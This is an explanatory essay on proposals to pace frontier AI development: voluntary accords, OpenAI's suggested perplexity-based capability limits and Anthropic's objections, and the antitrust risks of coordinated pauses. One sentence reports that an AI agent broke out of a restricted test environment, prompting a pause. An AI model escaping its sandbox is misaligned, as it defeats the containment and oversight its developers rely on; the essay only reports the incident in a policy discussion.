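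The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves", though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

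### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

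OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (In practice, models predict parts of words.) If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Loss, the measure developers use in training, is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

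Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Loss does not measure that later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

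Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the first drawback. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of abilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If closed models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, especially if a cap led companies to put more effort into methods it did not cover.

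The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI has offered some evidence of good faith. By its own account, it halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and the pause hurt it competitively.

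### Safety agreements and antitrust law

An agreement of this kind is easier to reach when there are few companies. Five developers form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while fifty would form 1,225. The southern railway cartel that organised the gauge change of 1886 had the same advantage. Published loss figures could also make it easier to see who is cheating on a safety agreement, as published freight rates did for the railways.

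Antitrust law exists to prevent much of this. Companies that agree to limit how good their products become are agreeing not to compete on quality, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Lawfare also reports that developers fear being investigated if they cooperate on safety. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court would not accept the harms of competition as a defense.

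Enforcers also have a historical reason for suspicion. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their pollution-control technology. The Justice Department sued in 1969, alleging that the carmakers had used the agreement to delay installing the technology. They settled without admitting this.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers may struggle to show that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim that the Baby Bells had agreed to stay out of each other's territory. The customers had relied on the companies' parallel behaviour and a public remark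 by Qwest's chief executive, and the Court found this insufficient.

Private talks that led to a common limit would carry much more antitrust risk than public statements. Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Winter and Bullock favour official guidance, or legal protection for companies that share specified kinds of safety information. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

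Earlier exemptions give some support to that suspicion. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to let railways and truckers set rates jointly, subject to the Interstate Commerce Commission's approval. Trucking companies kept part of that exemption until 2008, long after Congress had opened their industry to competition. Sharing test results is a much smaller exception than setting prices, but agreeing to limit capability is closer to price-setting.

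A limit set by law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making one. They could also lobby for it together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. The ruling protects AI companies that lobby for a safety limit, even one that only they could meet.
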